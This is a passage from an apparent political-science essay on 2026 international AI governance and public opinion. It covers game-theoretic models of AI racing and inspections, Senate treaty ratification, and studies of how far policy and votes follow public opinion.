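| United States | New Delhi declaration, talks and a military understanding with China | Paris declaration, UN panel, worldwide governance | Safety first, no clear preference on national or international rules | Poor on safety, unclear on international rules |
| China | Paris and New Delhi declarations, UN panel, talks and a military understanding with the United States | Call for binding safety measures (abstained) | Leans to safety, prefers national rules | Good on national control |
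| European Union | Paris declaration | None of these proposals | Germany only: safety first, prefers international rules | Fairly good |
| United Kingdom | New Delhi declaration | Paris declaration | Safety first, prefers international rules | Mixed |

Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the EU's approach comes closest to what people want, because it emphasises safety, public authority and international cooperation. Germany was the only EU member in their experiment, so the approach may not match public opinion elsewhere in the bloc. European leaders also feel pressure to compete. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that a race to develop advanced AI was under way and that France intended to take part, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an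 open model, to avoid depending on the great powers, as 정 reported.

Whether China's policy matches public opinion depends on which public it is compared with. Lundgren and Tallberg find Chinese policy on international rules out of line with average opinion across all seven countries. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which is what their government mostly practises. In its diplomacy, the government favours international rules more than those respondents do. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July 2026, according to EconoTimes.

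In the United States, the gap between public opinion and policy is wide on safety and on whether government or companies should be in charge. It is much harder to measure on international rules, because American opinion on them is unclear. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of respondents in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but some may have been thinking of jobs or data centres. The charge that Trump is defying the public is therefore stronger for domestic rules than for international ones.

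### Why each rival fears restraint

A leader who wants to do what the public asks may still refuse an agreement for fear that the other side will sign it and cheat. Game theorists describe this problem with a table of payoffs. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are invented, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

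| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rivals A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But if B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1. Signing an agreement that nobody can check doesn't help, because it doesn't change these values.

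Inspections can change these payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early, and that if they do, the other side starts racing too, leaving both with 1. The cheat then gets either 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5, while the side that kept its word gets either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5.

| With inspections | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
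| A races | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B's choice to restrain or race, so verification makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these numbers, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Better inspections would lower that threshold, to about a 6% chance that B complies if inspectors caught 90% of cheats.

All this assumes that the honest side can catch up once it discovers the cheating. If a few months of secret work could produce a lasting lead, even reliable detection might come too late. Software improvements would also be harder for inspectors to find than large data centres, which use many chips and a lot of electricity.

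Much of the dispute over a slowdown is about the 4 in the first table, the payoff for winning the race. Someone who fears that developers could lose control of advanced AI would make that number much lower, because winning would endanger the winner too. If it fell below 3, and both sides knew it, mutual restraint could hold even without inspections. Trump evidently does not share that fear. He told an audience in Los Angeles by telephone in September that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen", Garekar reported.

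If American voters would punish a president for breaking an agreement, that president would have less to gain from cheating, and China would have more reason to trust the United States. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so their public gives the United States much less assurance in return. American public opinion can't reassure a president about China, which is one reason inspections matter so much.

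### Two negotiations at once

Leaders who trust each other must still get an agreement accepted at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in 1988 as part of a two-level game, in which leaders must win over the people at home who can block an agreement, such as legislators, ministers or powerful interest groups. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

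Suppose possible AI agreements are rated from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt), and China's leaders would accept anything from 3 to 7. Suppose also that 55 of the 100 American senators would accept anything up to 5, but only an agreement rated 2 or lower would win two-thirds of the Senate. The two countries could settle on 3, 4 or 5 if a simple majority were enough, but no agreement is possible if approval takes two-thirds, even though most senators would accept one.

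A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by saying that the legislature would never accept it. But the other side may then doubt that any deal will survive. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader cannot get a promised deal ratified, to distinguish them from cases where a leader breaks the promise deliberately. For a Chinese negotiator who had made concessions in return, the result would be much the same in either case.

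Leaders have their own preferences and can refuse to negotiate an agreement that their country would accept. This is closer to the American situation on worldwide AI rules in 2026. The president does not want to negotiate a treaty limiting advanced AI, so the Senate has had none to reject. The ratification rule would matter most to a later president who wanted to negotiate one.

### Thirty-four senators

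Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block it. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and contain fewer than one in ten Americans. A treaty could therefore fail even if a large national majority supported it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so any AI treaty would almost certainly need votes from both.

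The Senate can also narrow the options before negotiators finish. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that limited emissions in rich countries without also limiting them in developing ones, such as China. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never asked the Senate to approve it. Senators could make a similar demand about AI, and many voters would probably think it reasonable.

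A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking Congress to approve an international agreement with simple majorities in both chambers. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, and the Senate vote of 61 to 38 would not have been enough for a treaty. For ordinary bills, though, senators usually need 60 votes to end debate.

A president can also make some executive agreements without asking Congress for new approval. Barack Obama joined the 2015 climate agreement this way. This route was fast, but the commitment did not last: Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties too, but a treaty that 67 senators supported probably has more defenders.

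Voluntary commitments are easier still to make. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI apparently took effect when two leaders agreed to it in a meeting. Such a commitment can work where each side already wants to comply, and it can prepare the way for a firmer one. It offers little protection against a rival who wants to cheat or a successor who disagrees.

None of these shortcuts gives a president new power over companies. The administration had to use export controls against Anthropic's models because the United States had no AI-specific safety law, as Garekar explained. An agreement to limit how American companies train AI would probably need a new act of Congress, whatever its legal form. Lawmakers from both parties agree that AI needs more guardrails, but even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years, according to Superville and Tang.

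Ratification is less of an obstacle elsewhere. The British government negotiates and ratifies treaties, although the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. In China, the Communist Party controls the legislature that approves treaties, so the country's reluctance to accept binding limits must come more from its leaders' own calculations than from difficulty getting a deal approved.

### Is refusal prudent?

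The argument against restraint without a reliable partner is serious. If the United States limited its companies while China carried on, China could gain an advantage in weapons or cyberattacks that would be hard to reverse, and the United States would have less to offer in any later negotiation. Voters who had asked for caution might still blame the president for the outcome, so even a president who cared only about re-election could reasonably refuse to impose limits. Security officials have particular reason to make this argument, since they would have to deal with the consequences.

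Supporters of international rules reply that most of them are not asking the United States to stop alone. Amodei asked for negotiations with China, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over the dangers of AI, called for "mutual slowing" by the two countries, as Superville and Tang reported. Poll questions about a weapons treaty or shared safety standards also describe commitments that other states would make. An argument against unilateral restraint therefore does not apply to these proposals.

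This reply is largely right, although public opinion is more mixed than it suggests. Some surveys have found majorities willing to risk the American lead for stricter domestic rules, but few have measured support for a pause that includes China. Supporters also have to show that China would accept inspections good enough to change both countries' incentives. Xi's calls for coordination are some evidence of interest, but he has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

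Uncertainty about China is a good reason not to sign an agreement that nobody can verify, but American officials should still find out what China would accept. They could use the new dialogue to ask which inspections each side would allow, without slowing American companies. If they never ask, Trump's dislike of regulation will be a better explanation than rivalry with China.

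## How often policy follows public opinion

A president who rejects what most voters say they want on AI may be unusual or typical. Political scientists have studied for decades how often American policy follows public opinion. Some have concluded that it does most of the time, others that the average citizen has almost no influence. Much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to measure.

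### Counting matches

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) looked for public influence on US policy by checking what the government did after opinion changed. It covered 1935 to 1979, using questions that pollsters had asked more than once. Holsti (1992) gives the study's counts in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, a research review. Opinion changed significantly 357 times, and policy changed afterwards in 231 of those cases. In 153 of the 231, or 66%, policy moved in the same direction as opinion. The rate was 70% in domestic policy and 62% in foreign policy.

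These rates are less impressive than they look, because policy that moved at random would still have matched the direction of public opinion about half the time. The 66% also leaves out the 126 cases in which policy did not change at all. With those included, a change in opinion preceded a matching change in policy only 43% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because sometimes the public had moved towards existing policy and no change was needed.

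Matches were more common when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American politics is responsive throughout. The order of events supports their finding, since a later policy can't have caused an earlier change in opinion. But Holsti points out that an administration can stage or provoke an event, watch opinion react to it, and then adopt the policy it had wanted from the start.

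Another early count, by the political scientist Alan Monroe, compared public opinion with policy, whether or not opinion had changed. Policy matched opinion in almost two-thirds of 222 cases from 1960 to 1974, and in 92% of those about foreign policy. One of Monroe's explanations for the higher foreign policy figure was that leaders can manipulate opinion about foreign affairs more easily. If he was right, some of that agreement came from the government influencing the public.

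The two methods would give different results for AI. Monroe's would show a mismatch on domestic safety rules, because most Americans want rules that they don't have. The other method, which studies changes in opinion, would have little change to measure. Quinnipiac found that dissatisfaction with AI regulation rose five points in a year, just short of the six-point difference that Page and Shapiro later used to identify a change in opinion. A study of change can miss a majority that has been large and steady from the start, even if that majority has waited a long time for the policy it wants.

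In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed studies of how public opinion affects policy. He concluded that the effect was substantial, that it was stronger on issues the public considered important, and that it remained strong when researchers took interest groups, parties and elites into account. He also thought it risky to generalise from these studies. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news, where politicians have most reason to listen to the public. Nobody had polled the public about the thousands of obscure decisions that governments make every year, so the studies probably overstate how often opinion matters.

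### Whose opinion counts

Policy can also match majority opinion because the majority wants the same thing as somebody more powerful. To separate their influence, researchers look at cases where the two disagree. In an invented example, a government considered 200 proposals, and researchers know whether most citizens and most business leaders supported each one.

| Who supports the proposal | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
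|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and business | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Business only | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Citizens only | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Neither | 80 | 16 | 20% |

Citizens supported 100 of these proposals and opposed the other 100. The government adopted 53 of those they supported and 27 of those they opposed, a difference of 26 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 5 points when we compare only proposals on which business took the same side. Citizens' support raised the adoption rate from 55% to 60% when business supported a proposal, and from 20% to 25% when business opposed it. Business support raised the rate by 35 points whichever side citizens took.

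Regression is a statistical method that makes this kind of comparison with several influences at once, and with degrees of support instead of a simple yes or no. It estimates how much the outcome would differ if one group's view changed and the others' stayed the same. The example also shows why the estimates can be fragile. Citizens and business agreed on 160 of the 200 proposals, so only the other 40 can show who had more influence. If the government had adopted three more of the proposals that only citizens supported, and three fewer of those that only business supported, the two groups would have appeared equally influential.

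In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used regression to analyze 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support among middle-income Americans and among those richer than 90% of the population, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

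The views of average citizens predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their estimated influence fell almost to zero when the regression also included the affluent and interest groups. A policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. The same difference in support among average citizens hardly altered the odds. Business groups had substantial influence of their own, while mass-membership groups had little or none.

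Critics soon reanalyzed the data behind the result, which had become famous as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015) ran the statistical model on simulated data and found that it tended to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. He also found that when average and affluent Americans disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those.

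Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want because the rich want it too are lucky rather than influential. They also objected to counting majorities, since that treats 51% and 90% support as the same and discards most of the differences between the groups. Both points are fair, but a method that must separate two groups who nearly always agree can't support a claim as strong as "no influence". That claim also fits poorly with the finding that the two groups win about equally often when they disagree. It is safer to conclude that average citizens have less influence than the average match between opinion and policy suggests, though nobody has measured precisely how much less.

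Even when 80% of the public wanted a policy change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time, a finding that hardly depends on this argument. Opponents can block a proposal at many points in American government, which gives the status quo an advantage. An AI treaty would be harder to achieve than most changes because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Who moves foreign policy officials

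Most of the 1,779 proposals concerned domestic matters. In *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, Page and Jacobs ask whether officials heed the public on foreign policy in particular. In 2005, the two political scientists had compared the public's influence with that of other groups, using surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations had carried out since 1974. The surveys asked many of the same questions of ordinary Americans, government officials, and leaders in business, labour and research, so Page and Jacobs could use regression to see which group's views best predicted those of the officials.

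Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence. Experts came next, although business may have influenced the experts too. Labour leaders had less influence, and the general public had considerably less than they did, except under particular conditions. Jacobs and Page found a similar pattern when they compared officials' views with the other groups' views in earlier surveys, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflected officials' influence on everyone else.

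The comparison has weaknesses that matter for AI. The people in these surveys who worked in government, business and research had often gone to the same universities, read the same newspapers and held one another's jobs at different times. They may have agreed because they were alike, not because any of them persuaded the others. A regression can adjust only for measured influences, and a shared outlook is hard to measure well.

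A more serious problem is that the surveys recorded what officials said they preferred, which may differ from what they did. Suppose an official privately thinks an AI treaty is foolish but supports one in office because an election is near. Her survey answer would suggest that the public had not influenced her, although it had changed her decision. A study of stated preferences can therefore miss much of the influence the public has when officials anticipate how voters will react.

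In analyses of actual decisions, people with money or good connections still appear to have more influence, though not quite in the same order. On 295 foreign policy issues from 1981 to 2002, the views of affluent Americans and of the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy discussion group with many corporate members, helped predict what the government did, but the positions of business lobbies did not. Companies may therefore have more influence through the experts and institutions they fund than through open lobbying, but the data can't show whether officials listened to the Council or the Council recommended what officials were already likely to do.

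Congress has sometimes followed voters closely on security. In 1981, at the start of Ronald Reagan's military build-up, representatives' votes on the Pentagon's budget reflected opinion in their districts, according to a study by Larry Bartels that Holsti describes. The effect held for many kinds of representatives and spending. Yet in a classic 1963 study, constituents' views had less effect on House members in foreign policy than in domestic policy. The 1981 build-up was expensive and much debated, which may explain the difference.

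### When people are watching

Such mixed results fit Knecht's theory that American presidents respond most to public opinion when many people are paying attention and agree. He tested it on a crisis and on a slower problem. The public paid attention throughout the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, most of all during the war. President George H. W. Bush tried to lead opinion for most of that time, and opinion influenced how he conducted the war more than his decision to start it.

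The famine in Ethiopia in the mid-1980s lasted more than four years, but Americans paid attention for only about three months. Knecht found that food aid policy closely matched what they wanted during only one short stage of the decision-making. A researcher who looked only at the three months of public attention would have concluded that policy followed opinion closely, even though opinion would have seemed barely to matter when averaged over all four years.

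Knecht argues that public attention can push presidents towards choices that are politically safer but usually less effective. A government under sudden pressure over AI might likewise prefer a quick public declaration to a slower agreement with inspections.

Presidents' budget proposals follow public opinion more closely on matters that people know from everyday life, such as schools and health care. In the AI debate, voters are more familiar with chatbots that talk to their children than with a shared standard for testing advanced models. Presidents who want re-election also respond more to public opinion as the vote approaches. Some presidents are more responsive because they believe more strongly than others that the public should have a say in foreign policy.

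Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* tested the role of salience across 58 countries. It examined whether governments were more willing to help the United States in 2003 if their citizens thought well of American foreign policy. To measure opinion, Goldsmith and Horiuchi used a Gallup International poll that asked people whether that policy had a positive or negative effect on their own country, and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. They looked at decisions on three matters that received very different amounts of press coverage: whether to send troops to Iraq, whether to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court, and how to vote on UN resolutions that Washington considered important.

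The table compares two hypothetical countries, one whose public was unusually critical of American policy and one whose public was unusually favourable to it. Both are average in wealth, trade, alliances, American aid and several other respects.

| Decision in 2003 | Press coverage | Critical public | Favourable public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Iraq | Heaviest | 0.2% | 64.1% |
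| Chance that an exemption from the court took effect | About a tenth of Iraq's | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes cast with the United States | Usually less than a twentieth of Iraq's | 47.5% | 55.8% |

Public opinion had some effect on all three decisions, but a large effect only on whether to send troops. The exact size of that effect is uncertain because 58 countries are few for an analysis with eleven other variables. The raw counts show a smaller difference in the same direction. Of the 29 countries with the most critical publics, 21% had sent troops by the end of 2003, compared with 55% of the rest. In one of Goldsmith and Horiuchi's further tests, the effect on troops could still be distinguished from chance, but the two smaller effects could not.

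Turkey's government had strong strategic reasons to support the war and said publicly that it wanted to. But 66% of Turks thought American foreign policy was bad for their country, and parliament overruled the cabinet in a vote that public opinion heavily influenced. Bulgaria's leaders also wanted to help. Only 28% of Bulgarians thought American foreign policy was bad for their country, and Bulgaria sent troops.

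Goldsmith and Horiuchi also checked whether public opinion mattered more in democracies and found no significant difference. They are cautious about this result because they studied few countries, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that Chinese citizens have as much influence over their government as Turks had over theirs. The result does suggest that elections are not the only reason governments worry about an angry public.

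AI was in the news throughout the autumn of 2026, but international AI rules are a much narrower subject. The United States' vote in February against appointing the UN's scientific panel was more like the exemptions from the court than like sending soldiers to war. A treaty to pause development would probably get far more coverage, and public opinion could then matter more than it has so far.

### What legislators do when they learn what voters think

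Unlike these researchers, Tomz and colleagues could vary public opinion while holding everything else constant, in their experiment with Israeli legislators. The legislators were more willing to use force in a hypothetical crisis if they were told that the public favoured it. They also expected serious political damage from going against the public, which is evidence of a motive for following it.

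Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia (2022) asked members of the British Parliament a similar question and found that information about public opinion affected their foreign policy preferences too. Two parliaments are a small sample, and a survey answer doesn't commit a politician to anything. Some members may also have given the public's wishes more weight in their answers than they would in private, because democratic politicians are supposed to care about them. Still, many members of both parliaments will have known that experts or party leaders could disagree with voters, and the information still affected their preferences.

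Tomz and colleagues also tested whether security policy affects which leaders voters select. They asked citizens in Israel and the United States to judge parties or candidates with randomly varied positions and characteristics. Security policy influenced these judgments as much as economic or religious policy did, so voters could in principle change foreign policy by changing who holds office.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that average citizens have almost no independent influence. This is partly because the experiments show what politicians do when they know what the public wants, and in ordinary political life they often don't know or are mistaken. The experiments also removed most competing influences. For example, the Israeli legislators answered without first hearing from donors or from generals warning about the consequences.

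The choice of issue matters at least as much. Israeli voters notice when their country goes to war, but many of the proposals in the American data were ones few voters ever heard about. Suppose that clear public support makes a government 20 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy when voters are watching, and makes no difference otherwise. If voters are watching one issue in ten, the average effect across all issues is only two points. An effect that small might easily look like zero in a regression, while an experiment on one of the watched issues would find the full 20 points, and both measurements would be correct.

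Stimson, a political scientist who has followed American opinion over long periods, argues that public opinion rarely matters because the public rarely cares enough to act on it, but that governments rise or fall in the exceptional periods when it does. This fits the evidence better than the view that policy always follows opinion or the view that it never does. It also means that governments' usual lack of response to polls on AI is a poor guide to what they would do if voters began to care.

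That prediction is hard to test because research on salience mostly compares issues that already differ in other ways. Wars get more coverage than court exemptions, but they also kill people and cost more, and leaders may respond to those facts directly. The experiments varied opinion but not the importance of the issue. To show that greater attention alone would make a government more responsive on AI, researchers would have to present legislators with the same proposal and the same level of public support, and vary only how closely the legislators thought voters were watching.

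### Should foreign policy follow the public?

Many scholars and diplomats have thought that governments shouldn't follow public opinion more closely, even if they could. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that people busy earning a living had neither the time nor the interest to understand distant events. By 1955 he was more alarmed, and wrote that public opinion had been "destructively wrong at the critical junctures", too pacifist in peacetime and too warlike in war. The political scientist Gabriel Almond feared that the public's moods were unstable, and that people were apathetic when they should have worried and panicked when they should have been calm.

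Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, thought that good foreign policy was rational and public preferences were emotional, so a government could not count on public support for the right course. George Kennan, the diplomat behind the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, compared democracy to a huge prehistoric monster with a tiny brain that ignores its surroundings until someone hurts it, then wrecks its own habitat in a rage. The historian Thomas Bailey wondered whether presidents might have to mislead the public for its own good.

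Early survey research seemed to support Lippmann's fears about a fickle public. Many Americans did not know basic facts about the world, and in the 1960s Philip Converse found that people's answers on one issue hardly predicted their answers on another, or even their answers to the same question two years later. He called such answers "non-attitudes". Holsti recounts that by then researchers had also concluded that the public had little effect on foreign policy. That conclusion was hard to reconcile with Lippmann's fears, since a fickle public can do little damage if the government ignores it.

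The Vietnam War changed some people's views of the public's judgment, including Lippmann's. He had wanted a stronger executive to resist the public, but he came to think the public wiser than the administration fighting the war. John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American deaths rose. Deaths are a crude measure of a war, but the public's response to them was not random.

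Page and Shapiro then examined more than 6,000 questions from American polls going back to the 1930s. Pollsters had asked nearly a fifth of them at least twice. Opinion on foreign policy was mostly stable, and at least as stable as opinion on domestic policy. Quick changes nearly always coincided with a war, a confrontation or some other event that a sensible person would have taken into account. Other researchers followed individuals over time and, after correcting for measurement error, found their views on foreign policy as stable as their views on domestic policy.

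None of this research found that the public was well informed. People seem to judge each issue that comes up by a few general beliefs, for instance about whether force is moral or whether their country should get involved abroad. Holsti calls these rules of thumb simple, perhaps even simplistic. More recent work on American policy opinions also supports the older doubts, as it estimates that only about 20% to 40% of citizens have stable views on many issues.

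Average poll results can stay steady even when individuals' answers vary, because near-random answers cancel out and leave the pattern set by people with firmer views. This may well happen in AI polls, which would explain how different pollsters can get similar totals even though screen layout sways many individual answers.

Individual errors don't cancel out, however, if everyone receives the same misleading information. In one of Page and Shapiro's analyses, television news accounted for most short-term changes in American policy opinions, so stable public opinion can still be wrong about a subject that the press covers badly. This is a worry with AI because few people can observe it beyond the products they use. The worry applies to AI companies' warnings as well as a president's reassurances.

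Morgenthau's objection is strongest on technical matters, which officials understand better than voters. Most voters can't judge whether inspectors would detect a secret training run or how many months China is behind, and a treaty written to satisfy a poll could easily get these things wrong. But voters don't need this knowledge to decide how much risk they would accept in return for faster growth, or whether a machine should choose whom to kill. Officials' expertise gives them no special right to overrule everyone else on those questions.

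## Why AI and foreign policy carry little weight in elections

Voters who want to take less risk with AI than their government does can vote it out, but only if AI affects how they vote. Before the November 2026 US midterms, polls gave very different impressions of whether it would. In July, Gallup (2026) asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned computers or technology. In October, 35% told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

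AI was in the news much more in the autumn than in July, which may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the questions.

### From under 1% to 35%

Gallup's interviewers did not read out a list of answers, so respondents had to think of their own, and they gave about 1.3 each on average. Of those surveyed, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% named immigration and 11% named the cost of living. In a sample of 1,200, a share below 0.5% means fewer than about six people. Some people who feared losing their jobs to AI could have said "unemployment" instead, but only 1% of respondents gave that answer.

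This kind of open question measures what comes to mind first, which is not quite the same as what affects a vote. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien has objected that it also does not separate whether an issue is important from whether it is a problem, as his fellow political scientist Joshua Busby explains in Duck of Minerva's *Foreign Policy Salience and the 2016 Election* (2016). For example, the economy may always be important to voters, but they are likely to call it a problem only when prices or unemployment are high. Similarly, AI could matter to many people who do not yet think of it as the country's biggest problem.

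AP-NORC's October survey let respondents call several issues important, and 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of these five issues. Questions like this keep people from leaving out an issue because they forgot it, but they let people call everything important without deciding what they would give up. Some people also rate nearly every issue highly, which makes it hard to compare one person's "very important" with another's.

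How important the economy appears to voters depends heavily on how a survey asks about it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about, 29% gave an economic answer. In Pew's October survey, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). That gap reflects the different questions more than any change in opinion over three months. When Ipsos asked respondents to describe the most important factors in their vote, 54% mentioned the economy or high prices, according to *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026).

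Other pollsters offer a list but limit the number of choices. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters chose AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports that in May, 1% of likely voters in closely contested congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress. Navigator's other survey let respondents choose five priorities instead of one, and 21% included AI.

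In October, Gallup asked registered voters to rate how important issues were to their vote for Congress. According to EconoTimes, 30% rated the construction of data centres extremely important, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, gives the economy and health care 50% each.

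| Survey in 2026 | What respondents did | AI | Economy | War or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Named the country's most important problem in their own words | Under 0.5% (computers or technology) | 28% (all economic problems) | 3% (war in the Middle East) |
| Navigator Research, May | Chose one top priority for Congress | 1% | Not compared here | 2% (conflict with Iran) |
| Puck, July | Chose the two most important issues facing the country | 4% | 45% (cost of living) | 9% (national security) |
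| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important in their vote | 35% | 85% | 64% (Iran war) |
| Gallup, October | Called an issue "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data centre construction) | 50% | 47% (situation in Iran) |

AI ranks well behind the economy in every survey that allows the comparison. That ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, which suggests they expected something similar.

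Despite Gallup's July result, many voters care about AI. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about four in ten registered voters in the AP-NORC survey wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress. About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, which few people would call a minor issue.

None of these surveys measured the salience of international AI rules. Someone who cares intensely about a data centre's effect on the local electricity supply may have no interest in a treaty with China. Others who chose AI may have been thinking of jobs, schools or their children's chatbots. International rules are therefore presumably less salient than AI as a whole, but the surveys don't show by how much.

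### Why distant policies seldom decide votes

How much an issue affects a voter's choice depends on its salience, or the weight she gives it, and on how different the candidates seem on it. Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 10 and an AI treaty a weight of 2. She rates candidate A two points better on the cost of living and candidate B five points better on the treaty. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives A a 20-point advantage on the cost of living and B a 10-point advantage on the treaty, so she votes for A. She would vote for B only if the treaty's weight rose above 4. If she saw no difference between the candidates on the treaty, it would not affect her choice, however much she cared about it.

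Foreign policy often carries little weight with voters because its effects are remote. *The Impact of Attitudes toward Foreign Policy Goals on Public Preferences* (Anand and Krosnick, 2003) describes an older view that most people engage only with policies that touch their own lives, such as taxes and health care. A weapons agreement with Russia has unclear effects on a family's daily life. By inference, an AI safety treaty would have the same difficulty, because its main benefit would be preventing accidents, and voters can't see accidents that didn't happen.

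Voters also need to know what politicians have done. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Alexandra Guisinger examined trade policy in the 2006 congressional elections, held the year after Congress narrowly approved a free trade agreement with Central America. She found that trade had low salience and that many voters did not know how their own members of Congress had voted on the agreement. Holding politicians accountable for this vote should have been relatively easy, because it was recent, close and on the public record. Voters would have even less information about AI diplomacy, where officials can weaken a proposal in private long before legislators vote.

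Even an issue that voters care about can have no effect on their choice when the parties take similar positions on it. In the 2000 presidential election, Al Gore and George W. Bush both promised strong action against terrorism. Anand and Krosnick found that people's views on stopping foreign terrorist groups did not predict which candidate they preferred, although 39% called the goal extremely important to them personally. On AI, members of both parties say they want guardrails. Voters who care a great deal about AI but trust neither party on it may have no reason to prefer either party's candidate on that issue.

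Finally, each citizen has one vote to cover every issue. In July 2026, 42% of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. Someone in the first group may strongly favour an AI treaty and blame Trump for blocking it. But if she would have voted against his party anyway, her view of the treaty has not lost the party a vote. Support for a treaty affects an election only when it changes someone's vote or brings someone to the polls who would have stayed at home.

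### When foreign policy views do count

Voters can still pay attention to the rest of the world despite these obstacles. John Aldrich, John Sullivan and Eugene Borgida examined surveys from the American elections of 1980 and 1984, when the arms race and relations with the Soviet Union were prominent issues. They looked at whether people had views on foreign policy, whether the issues came readily to mind, and whether people saw a difference between the candidates.

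Anand and Krosnick report that at least 80% of respondents gave their own position on each issue, and at least 60% could also tell the candidates' positions apart. More than a third named an international issue as the country's most important problem. Foreign policy views predicted how people voted at least as well as domestic ones, even after the researchers adjusted for party identification and attitudes towards the candidates.

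The choice of issues probably made foreign policy look more important than it usually is. The surveys covered only a few foreign issues, mostly ones already in the news, and one of them, military spending, also affects jobs and taxes at home. The results are better evidence that foreign policy can matter under favourable conditions than that it normally does.

In June and July 2000, Anand and Krosnick surveyed more than 7,000 Americans online about a broader range of 15 foreign policy goals, from helping poor countries feed their people to building missile defences. Respondents said whether the government should pursue each goal and how important it was to them personally. They also rated Gore and Bush from 0 to 100. Anand and Krosnick read the candidates' speeches and found clear differences between them on ten of the goals.

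Views on those ten goals predicted which candidate people preferred, while views on the other five had little or no connection with it. Subtracting each person's rating of Bush from their rating of Gore gives a score between minus 100 and plus 100. On average, this score was 56 points higher among people who thought it very good to stop other countries from polluting the environment than among those who thought it very bad. For stopping terrorists, the difference was zero.

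A goal's issue public also mattered. Anand and Krosnick defined its core as the people who called the goal extremely important to them personally. This core ranged from 6% of respondents for turning undemocratic governments into democratic ones to 39% for terrorism, and it was 27% for pollution by other countries.

On most of the goals, people's views predicted their candidate preference more strongly the more important the goal was to them. For example, among people who considered it unimportant to help resolve disputes between other countries, those most in favour of doing so leaned towards Gore by about 6 points more than those most opposed. Among people who considered it extremely important, the difference was about 44 points. There were exceptions, such as strengthening allied armies, where views had no effect among those who cared most.

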